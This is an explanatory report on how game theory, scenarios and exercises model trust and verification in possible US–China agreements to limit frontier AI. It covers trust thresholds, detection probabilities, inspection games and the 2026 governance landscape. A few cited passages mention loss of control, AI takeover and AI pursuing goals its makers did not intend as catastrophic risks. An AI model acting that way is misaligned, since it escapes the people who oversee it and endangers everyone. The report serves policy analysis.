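# How models and scenarios treat trust and verification between AI developers and international monitors

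## Who the players are and what the models assume

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the work of building their successors. Governments, researchers and some developers have discussed international agreements to slow or limit that work, above all between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. The two countries have no binding agreement of this kind. To study how one might hold or fail, analysts use mathematical games, written scenarios and exercises in which people play governments and companies. With each method, they have to decide whether the companies, governments and inspectors keep their word, and the result often depends on that decision.

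### What an agreement would oblige people to do

The proposals vary in strictness. At the strict end, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose halting progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research, while existing safe applications would stay available. A less strict proposal is to "pace" development, which means slowing it without stopping it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the newsletter Amodo, reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support tools for doing this. A shared set of safety tests would be less strict still. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries expected to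 exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An agreement could make such practices mandatory.

An inspector would need different evidence for each duty. For a limit on training, the inspector would need to know how much computing went into a run. For a test requirement, they would need to know whether the company deployed the same model that passed the test. A ban on a line of research is probably the hardest to verify, since a small team can do a lot of research without a large data centre. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, treat turning a governance goal into a concrete claim that someone can check as a problem in its own right. For example, an inspector could check the claim that "this data centre ran no training job above a certain size between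 March and June", but not a pledge to "develop AI responsibly".

Verification matters because a side that secretly breaks an agreement could gain a large advantage. If one side stops and the other continues in secret, the side that stopped may lose a lead it cannot win back. The Associated Press, in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying that, in contrast with Cold War nuclear agreements, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Amodo disagrees about verification and holds that technical tools could let both countries pace development without naive trust. Neither thinks promises alone would be enough, but they disagree about what inspectors could find out, which is partly an engineering question.

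### The four players

The developer is a company or state project that trains frontier models. Its home government has legal power over it, and may use that power to restrain the developer or to help it cheat. The rival government is the other party to the agreement and has developers of its own, so the United States and China are each both a home government and a rival. The monitor checks compliance, and could be an international body, the rival's inspectors or an outside auditor.

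Most formal models of such agreements have only states as players. They treat the developer as part of its state, assuming that once the government signs, its laboratories comply and it knows everything they know. This simplifies the mathematics and fits a state project reasonably well, but it fits a private company rather badly.

The simplification can hide a lot about the situation in 2026. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, though some states have passed laws on incident reporting. They also note that the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has a budget of about $15 million a year and the British institute almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in the previous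 year and British developers one. China's government has wide authority over its technology companies, but it spreads oversight across the Cyberspace Administration, several ministries and other agencies, and has no specialised central body for AI safety.

A government in this position could sign an agreement in good faith and break it unknowingly because one of its companies secretly violated its terms. It could also know about the violation and shield the company. A model with two states treats the second case as ordinary cheating but leaves out the first, even though the first calls for a different remedy, such as better domestic reporting instead of a threat against the other state.

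Modellers also commonly reduce the monitor to a detection probability, q, which is the chance that a violation is discovered in time for a response. This leaves out the employers, budgets and reasons to overlook violations that real auditors and inspectorates have.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

A formal game specifies the players, the choices open to them, what each knows when choosing, and a payoff for each player in each outcome. A payoff is a number representing how much the player values the outcome, taking into account everything that matters to the player, such as money, security, prestige and the risk of catastrophe. In the simplest game about an AI agreement, two parties each choose once between restraining themselves and advancing. One party's payoffs are as follows.

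| | Rival restrains itself | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Party restrains itself | C | S |
| Party advances | T | R |

C is the payoff when both restrain themselves, T when the party alone advances, R when both race and S when only the rival advances. (Many textbooks use R for the reward of mutual cooperation. In this notation it stands for racing.)

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose R is 1 and S is 0 for both parties. If both are racing and one stops, its payoff falls from 1 to 0, so racing is an equilibrium. Whether mutual restraint is also an equilibrium depends on C and T. Suppose C is 3. If T is 4, a party gains 1 by cheating on a rival that complies, so restraint breaks down and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If T is 2, a party loses 1 by cheating, so restraint can last as long as each side expects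 it of the other, and the game is a trust dilemma.

Nobody can measure these four numbers, so analysts choose them based on their views about AI. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to escape its makers' control will set T low, since the winner of the race shares in the disaster. President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins", quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), implies a very high T. Two analysts can therefore do the same algebra correctly and reach opposite conclusions about whether an agreement would last.

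### Three kinds of analysis

In a formal game, the analyst states the assumptions and derives what follows. This is useful because a reader can find the assumption a result depends on, change it, and check whether the result still holds. But the analyst has to leave things out to make the problem solvable, and a valid proof can still rest on badly chosen payoffs.

A written scenario is a narrative of how events might unfold, usually with dates and named institutions. One example is the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, which recommended a US–China agreement called Plan A. A scenario can include things that a small game cannot, such as a divided cabinet, a press leak or a delayed data centre. But the author decides whether a hidden programme is discovered. A story in which inspectors catch the cheat is evidence that the author finds this plausible, and perhaps that the steps fit together,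 but it can't be used to estimate how often inspectors would succeed.

In a role-played exercise, people play governments, companies or inspectors, and an umpire rules on what happens next. Some researchers now give these roles to AI agents. The players make the decisions instead of the author, so an exercise can produce moves that nobody planned. But the umpire's rulings and each player's briefing still shape the outcome, and an exercise played once is a single case. Players also know that nothing real is at stake, which may make them bolder than a minister would be.

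### The cooperative and the distrustful setup

All three kinds of analysis rest on assumptions about how the parties behave. The two extremes are a cooperative setup, in which everyone involved follows the agreement, and a distrustful one, in which any part of the setup may fail, so compliance has to be in each party's own interest.

| Matter | Cooperative setup | Distrustful setup |
|---|---|---|
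| Reports | Developers and governments report truthfully | Either may leave out chips, training runs or test results |
| Monitor | Honest and competent | May make mistakes, take sides or depend on the party it checks |
| Detection | Every violation comes to light in time, and nobody faces a false accusation | Some violations escape notice, and some findings are false alarms |
| Response | A violation always brings the agreed penalty | Governments may hesitate, quarrel over the evidence or excuse an ally |
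| Disclosure | Information given to the monitor harms nobody | It may expose trade secrets, security weaknesses or military work |

Assumptions about the players compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer starts a forbidden training run. The monitor's staff notice it in time with a probability of 0.8. If they notice it, they report it faithfully with a probability of 0.9, and the governments that receive the report act on it with a probability of 0.7. The chance that the violation meets any response is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.5. An analyst who looked only at detection and took the other two steps for granted would put it at 0.8, and one who assumed full cooperation would put it at 1. A developer or government deciding whether to cheat cares about the combined probability.

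Cooperative setups are still useful because they show whether an agreement would be worth having if everything went well. If it wouldn't be, there is no reason to design inspections for it. Distrustful setups show how well a proposal would hold up if parties tried to cheat. They can also mislead. An analyst who assumes that everyone cheats unless watched will tend to recommend very intrusive inspections, and a state may reject an agreement that requires them even if it would have complied with a milder one.

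Few analyses sit wholly at one extreme. An author may assume that both governments might cheat but that the inspectors are honest, or may doubt the inspectors but assume that punishment follows automatically. The five rows are therefore best read separately, because asking whether a model assumes trust is too coarse a question.

### What exists in December 2026

The arrangements now in place are mostly voluntary. In September 2026 President Trump and executives of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Business Standard describes four layers in the accord: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the external reviewer. Trump called the accord "morally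 binding", but it creates no legal duty. It also doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a single method of testing.

In December the accord's six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted deadlines. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* says only that the companies "will aim to" convene board committees by the end of January. Lee and Hedlin add that the accord does not oblige companies to report to regulators. These auditors are monitors only in a limited sense, because the developer hires them and its own board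 reads their findings, so a foreign government would learn little.

At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a line of communication for AI incidents. War on the Rocks notes that neither has an enforcement or verification mechanism, and classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi urged coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the meeting that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

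The new global body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China Daily, *Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026), and China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members and said that China was the first to ratify. The ministry also said that the organisation is still taking shape and will concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. RCC, an association of communications authorities from post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source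 software, and does not mention inspection. The UN General Assembly had already set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, both for assessment and discussion.

Pressure for something stronger comes mainly from researchers. In October 2026 about 400 scientists called for an international body on AI. Shih and colleagues followed on 24 November with their paper on verification. They discuss three complementary approaches, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The paper's twelve authors include Americans, Chinese and people from other countries, which matters because each side has little reason to believe results from a method that only the other side's experts have examined.

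None of these global or US–China arrangements gives an international inspectorate a known right to enter an American or Chinese developer and check its work. The nearest existing powers belong to regulators acting within their own markets. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models that companies, including foreign ones, offer in the Union. That power depends on access to the EU market and does not enforce an agreement between rivals. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, but the rules give no independent outsider ongoing access inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving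 evaluators in the United States this kind of access, similar to an employee's, but US regulations do not require it.

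## Trust as a belief and as a matter of payoffs

Officials who say they don't trust a rival to keep an AI agreement may mean that their own government would comply if the rival did, but they expect the rival to cheat. Or they may mean that cheating is so advantageous that a government would do it whatever it expected of the other side. Inspections can help with the first concern by supplying evidence of what the rival is doing. They help much less with the second, because proof that the rival is complying only confirms that there is something to gain by cheating.

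### Prisoner's dilemma and trust dilemma

The order of the four payoffs shows which of these problems the parties have. The order is T > C > R > S in a prisoner's dilemma and C > T ≥ R > S in a trust dilemma. A government can therefore tell which game it is in by asking whether it would rather be the only one to advance (T) or have nobody advance (C).

The same two countries can face a different game for each decision. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates the choice to build nuclear weapons from the choice to use them. If each side can retaliate after any attack, the choice to use them is a trust dilemma. A state that would like to be the only one with a bomb may still not want to use it first. It also matters whether an AI agreement covers building a system or using it against someone.

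### How much trust restraint requires

Let p be the probability that a party gives to the rival's restraint. If the party restrains itself, it can expect pC + (1 − p)S on average. If it advances, it can expect pT + (1 − p)R. Restraint is at least as good when

p(C − T) ≥ (1 − p)(R − S),

and in a trust dilemma this rearranges to

p ≥ (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S)).

Here C − T is what a party gives up by cheating on a rival that complies, and R − S is what it loses by complying while the rival cheats. With C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, the party needs p to be at least 2/3 to comply. At p = 0.6, complying is worth 2.4 and cheating 2.6, so the party cheats. At p = 0.7, the values are 2.8 and 2.7, so it complies.

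In a prisoner's dilemma played once, no probability p that the rival will show restraint is high enough to make restraint the better choice. Suppose the payoffs are C = 3 for mutual restraint, T = 4 for advancing while the rival restrains, R = 2 when both advance, and S = 0 for restraining while the rival advances. Restraint is then worth 3p and advancing is worth 2 + 2p, so advancing is better by 2 − p, which is still 1 when a party is certain that the rival will show restraint.

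At the other extreme, restraint needs no trust. A reader's comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game called "Doomsday", in which an attack by either side ruins both equally. R then equals S, and the threshold falls to zero. Someone sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, should see the AI race this way.

Two governments that both want restraint can still end up racing. Suppose each has trust-dilemma payoffs and will hold back only if p, the probability it assigns to the other holding back, is at least 2/3. Neither can see the other's payoffs, and each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs and will cheat regardless. The highest p that either can reasonably hold is then 0.6, so both race. If each put that chance at 20%, p could be as high as 0.8 and restraint would be possible, but not certain, because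 each government also has to believe that the other trusts it enough.

### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The title refers to calls for a US crash programme, like the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence. Supporters of such a programme assume that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they count against racing.

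Katzke and Futerman start with the risk of war. Nuclear powers deter each other because each can retaliate after an attack. A superintelligence that could remove this ability would threaten a rival's survival, so the rival might attack data centres and chip factories before it was built. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might expect to win, which implies a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

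A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI system it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is to lose control, but they point out that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its maker. They also argue that only very fast progress could give anyone a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with slow progress, and that fast progress leaves little time to develop methods of control.

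If a state kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman argue that in the United States this would probably undermine the liberal democracy that supporters of the race want to defend.

If these dangers are serious enough, a government would prefer that nobody build superintelligence to building it alone, so C exceeds T. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0. (Their text fits their payoff table only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair.) The trust threshold is then 1/9, so a government would hold back even if it thought the rival was much more likely to cheat than to comply.

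Katzke and Futerman think verification doesn't need to be close to perfect, because neither side wants to cheat on a rival that complies. The inspectors' main job is therefore to create some initial trust. After that, Katzke and Futerman expect trust to reinforce itself as each side sees the other keep the treaty. They consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than technology.

The conclusion depends heavily on how far C exceeds T, and another example in the same paper gives a very different result. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore does better by building, and would stop only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10%. This makes the trust threshold 0.9 instead of 1/9.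 Including war and the concentration of power, which the example leaves out, would lower the threshold, but nobody knows by how much.

Katzke and Futerman also write that the necessary trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is true only if C − T grows as well. With C = 10, T = 9, R = 2 and S = 0, mutual restraint is far better than a race, yet the threshold is still 2/3. Anyone making this argument therefore has to show both that a race would be terrible for everyone and that winning it alone would be bad for the winner. Some governments may disagree with the second claim. A ruler who expects to hold the new power at home could see its concentration as a benefit.

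### Which estimates change the game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model for the US research organisation RAND that can produce either game. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first and gets a payoff of A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, which stands for risks such as misuse, loss of control and war. (This small c is separate from C, the payoff of mutual restraint.)

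By accelerating alone, a country raises the prize it can expect by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is larger. Their payoffs also yield a simple trust threshold. If g stands for (0.5 − x)(A − B), then C − T equals c − g and R − S equals g, so the threshold is g/c. In words, it is the advantage of racing divided by the shared risk.

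The following table uses invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, which make g equal to 20.

| Shared cost c | C | T | R | S | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 25 | 60 | 55 | 35 | 15 | Trust dilemma | 0.8 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | Trust dilemma | 0.5 |
| 100 | 60 | −20 | −40 | −60 | Trust dilemma | 0.2 |

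The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when c rises above 20. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by 400. Then c is 16 if acceleration makes a catastrophe 4 percentage points more likely, and 24 if it makes one 6 points more likely. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

Estimates of the advantage matter as much as estimates of the risk. With c at 25, lowering the slower country's chance of being first from 0.25 to 0.1 raises g to 32 and turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. A bigger gap between the prizes for first and second place has the same effect. A government that wants restraint could therefore try to raise the rival's estimate of the danger, and it could also offer to share the benefits of AGI, which would raise B.

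Some of the model's assumptions limit what it can show about a treaty. Mutual restraint in the model means a slower race, in which AGI still arrives and each country has an even chance of coming second, whereas in *The Manhattan Trap* it means nobody builds superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries agree on all the numbers. If one thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 25, the less worried country will accelerate whatever happens, and the more worried one will follow once it realises this.

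Governments can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds. Repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that cheats loses the other's cooperation in later rounds. But AGI might arrive in any round and end the game before the other side can respond.

Suppose each country keeps to the baseline pace until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good, and that their returns from ordinary AI are the same whatever they do. The RAND equations then imply that restraint holds if c is greater than g times the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. With g at 20 and c at 10, a game played once is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, however, a country that cheats gains only 2 on average and loses 10. Once the chance rises above 50%, cheating is worthwhile again. Such an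 agreement would be weakest when AGI was close, and it works only if each country notices the other's acceleration before the next round.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both countries sabotage each other. It then adds "wonder weapons", which a breakthrough might make possible, as well as repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition, including repetition, strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

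A 2% yearly risk of catastrophe looks small beside a lasting military advantage, but it accumulates to about 33% over 20 years. A government that considers only this year's risk may therefore see a prisoner's dilemma where one with a longer view sees a trust dilemma.

Governments may race to build AGI even when they recognise the danger. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe, when standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait if the outcome is extremely uncertain. Tan explains this with a game in which each side tries to pre-empt the other. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* also uses the phrase "suicide region", for a situation in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

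In the notation used here, that fear means a very low S. With C = 4, T = 3 and R = 2, lowering S from 0 to −20 raises the trust threshold from 0.67 to 0.96. This is still a trust dilemma in which both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each would need to be almost certain that the other would hold back. Hostility towards the rival can have a similar effect. Katzke and Futerman concentrate on how bad it would be to win, while the suicide-region argument is about how bad it would be to lose. Both dangers grow if superintelligence is decisive, so believing that it is decisive isn't enough to determine how much trust is necessary.

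### How expecting a race can cause one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also arrive at a trust dilemma, but they change one payoff at a time, which makes it easier to see which of their claims matter most.

| Claim | C | T | R | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| A race carries several separate risks of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
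| The winner may not gain a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, so the thresholds in the last column are only illustrations. They lower only R to account for catastrophic risks, which include AI takeover, misuse and preventive war, and this leaves a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes only when they also cast doubt on the winner's advantage and add the benefits of cooperation. They could have lowered T too, since a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. Deterrence might also be better modelled as a lower T than as a higher C, because it works by making a lone advance less rewarding.

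Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's most distinctive argument is that racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. A country that starts to race gives its rival a reason to think that racing is necessary and mutual restraint impossible. The rival then races too, which seems to prove the first country right. They argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many advanced models openly. That evidence is now more than a year old, but the argument about expectations doesn't depend on it.

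The trust threshold shows how this could happen. Suppose two governments each need p to be at least 2/3, and each currently puts it at 0.7. A minister in one country announces that the race is inevitable, and the other government's estimate falls to 0.6. It now does better by advancing, even though nobody's payoffs have changed. When the minister's government finds out, it advances too, and both get 2 instead of 4. In a prisoner's dilemma the speech would have made no difference, since both would have raced anyway. The self-fulfilling prophecy is therefore a danger only if the game is a trust dilemma or the governments would have treated it as one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

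### Signalling restraint

A government that wants to avoid this spiral has to convince its rival that it doesn't intend to cheat. Saying so is weak evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would say the same. International relations scholars therefore study costly signals, which are actions that require some sacrifice and may be more believable than words as a result.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could use such signals to show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. This restraint applies to how AI is used, so the United States could still build the most powerful systems first. The aim is to keep a frightened rival from starting a preventive war.

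Patell and Guest's model has a restrained type of US government, which would gain nothing by overpowering the rival, and an aggressive type, which would gain a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war and that an aggressive government would gain 50 by overpowering the rival later. The government could try to signal restraint with a sunk cost, which it bears now and can't recover. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would also keep its chance to gain 50. The rival learns nothing from the signal, since an aggressive government would match any sunk cost that a restrained one would accept. Patell and Guest find the same problem with instalment costs, which a government bears later, whatever it does.

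A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise is more useful. The government could stake its reputation on a public pledge, which scholars call tying hands, or hand over a deposit that it gets back if it keeps its promise. If the penalty for attacking is at least 50, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its word. The rival still doesn't know whether the government is aggressive, but it has less reason to care. Because this kind of signal changes the payoffs, it can help where a change in beliefs would not.

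It is hard to make the penalty large enough. A state with overwhelming power might care little about its reputation, and if AI makes it vastly richer, a deposit that looks enormous today could become trivial. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Katzke and Futerman are more pessimistic and doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh the stakes when a state's survival is at risk.

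Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could begin soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how AI models should behave, give Congress more control over the use of force, and increase oversight of secret weapons programmes. They don't expect any one of these measures to be enough alone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours restraint and assurance over threats of preventive war, but wants the restraint to be mutual.

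Patell and Guest's stronger proposals are much more speculative. The United States could keep AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them after a US attack. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or systems that automatically disable important US assets if it strikes first. But an aggressive US government could try to take the chips back by force or build other weapons without the restrictions, and a rival might trick an automatic system into disabling US assets when the United States hadn't struck first. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such measures today.

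A government's intentions can also change after it has sent its signal, through an election or because power changes the people who hold it. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival refrains from war only if the chance of such a change, multiplied by the rival's loss from domination by the United States, is no greater than its loss from fighting now. If the rival would lose 10 units from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate a chance of up to 10%.

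That standard is hard to meet if the rival is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less sure, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that the United States will gain such power and a 40% chance that it would then abuse it. The combined risk is 12%, which is enough to justify a war. If modest measures reduced the 40% to 30%, the combined risk would fall to 9%, and the rival would do better to wait.

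## Verification as a substitute for trust

Inspections give a government evidence about its rival and expose its own programme to that rival. A government that expects inspectors to find a secret training run has less reason to start one. Verification can therefore support restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone is never enough.

### How much detection deters cheating

Suppose a party cheats on a rival that complies. With probability q, the monitor finds the violation in time, the agreement ends and both sides race, so the party gets R. Otherwise it gets T. Cheating is worth qR + (1 − q)T on average and complying is worth C, so complying is at least as good when

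q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

Here T − C is the gain from cheating successfully, and T − R is what a cheating party loses if the monitor finds out. With C = 3, T = 4 and R = 2, the threshold is one half. At q = 0.4, cheating is worth 3.2, so the party cheats. At q = 0.6, it is worth 2.8, so the party complies.

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition for arms control treaties in general. If d is the gain from an undetected violation and b the loss from a detected one, both compared with compliance, the chance of detection must exceed d/(b + d). In the example, d and b are both 1.

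The threshold for q rises quickly as the payoff T grows. If T is 10 instead of 4, q has to be at least 7/8, and if T is 100, it has to be about 99%. An analyst who thinks a secret lead in AI would be decisive will therefore demand nearly perfect verification, while one who expects a modest lead can accept much less reliable verification.

A party that hardly minds racing is also harder to deter, because going back to the race barely punishes it. If R is 2.8 instead of 2, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from one half to 0.83. Governments could add a further punishment, such as trade sanctions. If R is 2 and sanctions reduce a caught cheat's payoff from 2 to 0, a detection probability of one quarter is enough.

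This depends on detection leading to a response. In the earlier example, the monitor noticed 80% of violations, but only about half met any response. Half is just enough to deter violations when T is 4, but when T is 5 the threshold is two thirds, and the same monitor would fail.

### Trading detection for trust

The condition above assumes that the rival complies. A government that doubts this also has to consider what happens if it complies and the rival cheats. Timely detection helps in that case too, because the government then gets R instead of S.

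Take the trust dilemma with C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, in which a government without any verification needs to put the chance of the rival's restraint at two thirds. Now give each side an even chance of detecting the other's cheating in time. Advancing alone is worth 2.5 on average instead of 3, and complying while the rival cheats is worth 1 instead of 0. If p is again the probability of the rival's restraint, complying is at least as good when

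4p + 1(1 − p) ≥ 2.5p + 2(1 − p),

which gives p ≥ 0.4. The same calculation for other values of q, and for the prisoner's dilemma with C = 3 and T = 4, gives the following thresholds.

| Detection probability q | Trust needed in the trust dilemma | Trust needed in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | No level is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | No level is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | Certainty |
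| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the chance of detection is 50%, a government can exercise restraint only if it is certain that its rival will too. Above 50%, the game is in effect a trust dilemma, and as detection improves, a government can have more doubt about its rival and still exercise restraint. Negotiators who aimed only for the basic deterrence threshold would leave no margin for such doubt.

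The table also assumes that both governments have the same estimate of q. A government might think that the monitor has an even chance of catching its rival but no chance of catching its own well-hidden programme. In the trust dilemma, it would still comply if it put the probability of its rival's restraint at 0.5 or more, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would cheat whatever it expected its rival to do.

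### When the monitor has to pay for inspections

So far q has been fixed, but a monitor decides how often to inspect, and inspections cost money. Game theorists study this choice with inspection games. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

A simple version, which Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out for crime and policing, has four quantities. A violation brings the party a gain, g. If the monitor inspects, the party also pays a penalty, p, which is larger than g. An inspection costs the monitor k, and catching a violation earns it a reward, r, which is larger than k. (In this game p is a penalty, not a level of trust, and g is unrelated to the racing advantage in the RAND model.)

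| | Monitor inspects | Monitor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Party violates | Party g − p, monitor r − k | Party g, monitor 0 |
| Party complies | Party 0, monitor −k | Party 0, monitor 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the monitor always inspects, the party complies. Inspecting a party that always complies wastes money, so the monitor stops. The party then violates, which makes inspection worthwhile again. A goalkeeper and a penalty taker have the same problem, because each can exploit the other's choice if it is predictable.

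In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. If the party violates with probability x, inspecting earns the monitor xr − k on average and not inspecting earns 0, so the monitor is indifferent when x = k/r. If the monitor inspects with probability y, violating earns the party g − yp on average and complying earns 0, so the party is indifferent when y = g/p.

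The violation rate does not depend on the penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that g is 4, p is 8, k is 1 and r is 5. The monitor inspects 50% of the time and the party violates 20% of the time. If governments double the penalty to 16, the party still violates 20% of the time, but the monitor inspects only 25% of the time. Over 100 periods, the expected number of violations that escape inspection rises from 10 to 15, out of an expected 20.

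In this model, a harsher penalty reduces violations only temporarily. The party would comply more often at first, but inspections would then catch fewer violations, the monitor would inspect less, and the party would return to its old rate of cheating. Governments could lower that rate by making inspections cheaper or rewarding the monitor more for what it finds. Halving the cost of an inspection, for example, cuts the violation rate from 20% to 10%.

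### Binding the monitor in advance

The paradox disappears if the monitor can announce an inspection rate and is sure to keep to it. In the example with a penalty of 8, the monitor could promise to inspect in 51% of periods, chosen by a public random draw. A violation would then be worth 4 − 0.51 × 8 = −0.08, so the party would always comply. Doubling the penalty becomes useful again, because inspecting in 26% of periods is then enough to deter violations.

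A monitor that deters cheating spends money on inspections that find nothing. If it were funded only by rewards for catching cheats, it would soon stop inspecting. The governments that benefit from compliance would have to pay for the inspections, which may be difficult to defend at home. Avenhaus mentions that in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the city's ticket inspectors recovered only about half their cost in fines. But if the inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines.

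A treaty may also limit the number of inspections. In a classic model by Dresher, the monitor has a fixed quota of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party violates at most once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the model to a party that may violate several times, with a possibly different reward each time. If the monitor commits to a random schedule, the party complies as long as any inspections remain and violates freely once they run out.

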